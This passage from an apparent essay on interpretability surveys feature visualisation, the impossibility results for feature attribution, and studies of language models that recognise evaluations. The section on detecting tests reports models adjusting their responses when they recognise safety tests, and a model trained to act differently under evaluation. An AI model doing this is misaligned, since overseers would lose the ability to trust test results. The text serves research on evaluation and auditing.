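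Feature visualisation synthesises images that can be even stranger. A computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make one unit of a network as active as possible, and people look at the result to see what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked whether an ordinary image classifier processes these images in the same way as photographs. For units that each represented a known class, such as "cat", they compared the activity that photographs and synthesised images of that class produced in earlier layers.

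In the first two-thirds of the layers, a synthesised cat image produced activity about as different from a cat photograph's as a photograph from another class did. The resemblance rose only in the last third, so the synthesised image excites the "cat" unit largely through a different route from the one that cat photographs take. A small classifier trained to tell the two kinds of image apart was right 99.49% of the time.

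Investigators can reduce the problem by building probes from real inputs. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee moved marks between X-rays, each part of the altered image came from a real X-ray, though the combination was new. In a masking test, investigators can cover an unimportant part of the picture with the same square to see how much of the fall in score comes from the square itself.

An unnatural probe can still clearly show which feature a detector responds to if the trained response is specific enough. When the researchers added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier called it a horse, so it was responding to the tag even though the picture was odd. A failure to respond is harder to interpret, because almost any disruption could cause it.

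### What an attribution leaves open

An attribution method gives each feature one number, which can be the same for detectors that behave very differently. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the darkness of a watermark, from 0 to 10, and the watermark in the picture has a darkness of 5. Three detectors all score 0 at darkness 0 and 0.5 at darkness 5. The first detector's score rises steadily. The second's reaches 0.5 at darkness 3 and then stays level. The third's reaches 0.8 at darkness 3 and then falls, passing 0.5 at darkness 5. Integrated gradients, measured from darkness 0, gives the watermark a credit of 0.5 in every case. But making the watermark slightly darker would raise the first detector's score, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's.

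Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black picture:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

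The theorem is about how the output changes when one feature varies within a small range around its current value. It assumes that the feature varies continuously within that range and that the baseline includes some values outside it. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough that, however they behave inside the range, they can follow any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

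Now take any two behaviours that the investigator wants to tell apart, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. For any test that uses only the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present instead. Each is the lowest value across all possible models. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is as good as this limit allows. The proof works because the model's behaviour away from the input can be changed to produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input.

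Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, because a worst-case result might not matter if ordinary training never produced such models. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but none did much better on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

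Their remedy is to skip the attribution and test the model directly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough random trials within the range will almost certainly reveal any sizeable effect. Suppose a 5% change in a feature could alter the output by more than 1%, and the output can change no faster than the feature. By their formula, five trials then detect the effect of one feature with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Ten pixels considered together need about 20,000 trials, and at the same rate of growth, 20 pixels would need roughly 200 million. The question is therefore still answerable despite the theorem, but the reliable method brings back the combinatorial problem.

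*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues for a separate limit: when features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If two features carry the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a single ranking can't describe every model correctly unless it leaves the pair unranked. This matters most to someone using models to learn about a dataset, since someone studying one particular model can accept a ranking that doesn't apply to others.

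A synthesised image is also a summary, and it leaves even more undetermined, because it shows roughly which input activates a unit most but little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activity doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a new input than always guessing the midpoint between those two activity levels. To show that synthesised images can mislead, they added a small circuit to a classifier so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its synthesised image could show something unrelated, such as a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

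Few investigators will encounter a network rigged in this way, but the finding that synthesised images take a different route came from an unmodified network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Detectors that recognise a test

A capable language model may detect when an investigator is testing it. If its behaviour depends on this, being in a test is one more feature of the input, and it is confounded with every probe.

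In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts from a collection of 746 came from evaluations or from real use. They chose the most effective questions for each model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

The models may themselves have been using a proxy. Every model tested judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. The researchers corrected for part of this effect. Their benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

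Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unprompted recognition inside six open models. They found a direction in each model's activity by comparing prompts that mentioned a real user with prompts that mentioned an evaluator. This direction separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer of every model. The messages and test questions also differed in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

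At least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't mention being tested, and the correlation between the internal measure and such mentions never exceeded 0.19. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. An investigator can't safely conclude that a model hasn't recognised the test just because its answers don't mention it.

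Some tests are much easier to recognise than others. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, which put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Results from such dramatic scenarios may be a poor guide to how often a model would recognise a pair of answers that differ only in length as a test.

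Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. In similar experiments described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only weak links between whether a model detects a test, whether it behaves differently in the test and whether edits can control it, but it studied the change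 in behaviour closely in only one model.

These results don't justify ignoring the problem or dismissing every test. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. A less drastic response is to treat the model's recognition of a test as a feature and vary it, by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test. Investigators can also try to remove the recognition from inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

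The problem is also much smaller for simpler detectors. For example, training a horse classifier doesn't reward it for distinguishing a test from ordinary use.

### What investigators can do with a model but not with a dog

A dog changes as the investigator tests it. If it earns food for responding to a probe, it learns to respond to that probe, and if it earns nothing, it may stop working. It also gets tired, and there is only one of it. An investigator can copy a model, run the copies side by side and keep their weights fixed, so the detector stays the same from the first probe to the millionth. An agent that keeps notes between runs can still learn from earlier probes, but the investigator can restore it to its starting state.

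A model that handled a thousand inputs a second would get through the six years of sniffing in about 17 minutes. Speed alone doesn't solve the general problem, because each further component doubles the number of subsets, and 1,157 components have more subsets than any computer could test. Speed is much more effective when combined with a good assumption. On inputs of up to several hundred words, Butler and colleagues' method reproduced the models' responses to masking about 15 to 25% more faithfully than methods that ignored combinations. Investigators can also check the surrogate's predictions against the original model on any number of new masks, which Guest and colleagues couldn't do with their dogs.

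Investigators can also vary a model's training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which would be impractical with dogs. Butler and colleagues looked for groups of training pictures that together influenced how an image classifier labelled a test picture. Some groups had more influence than the sum of their pictures' separate effects, and others had less because their pictures contained similar information. Someone who suspects that a few training examples taught a model a proxy could use such a search to decide which ones to remove before retraining.

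Researchers can run tests inside a model that wouldn't be practical in a dog. Butler and colleagues applied their search to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the components that move information between words. Because the search took account of how heads work together, it could remove more of them on a set of exam questions than a method that scored each head separately. This is useful evidence about which heads are dispensable, but it doesn't identify the features they handle.

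Researchers can control exactly how an edit changes a model's numbers, but not always how it affects the model's features, as the attempt to delete red showed. Large edits can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activity strongly along their test-recognition direction, one model returned empty answers. Smaller pushes made several models more likely to mention being tested, which is better evidence of a causal link than the weak correlations were.

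The advantages have been least decisive when investigators didn't know what they were looking for. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered internal activity helped with only some of the models. The agent that audited Marks and colleagues' model could question it freely and had written descriptions of its internal activity, but still failed in most attempts.
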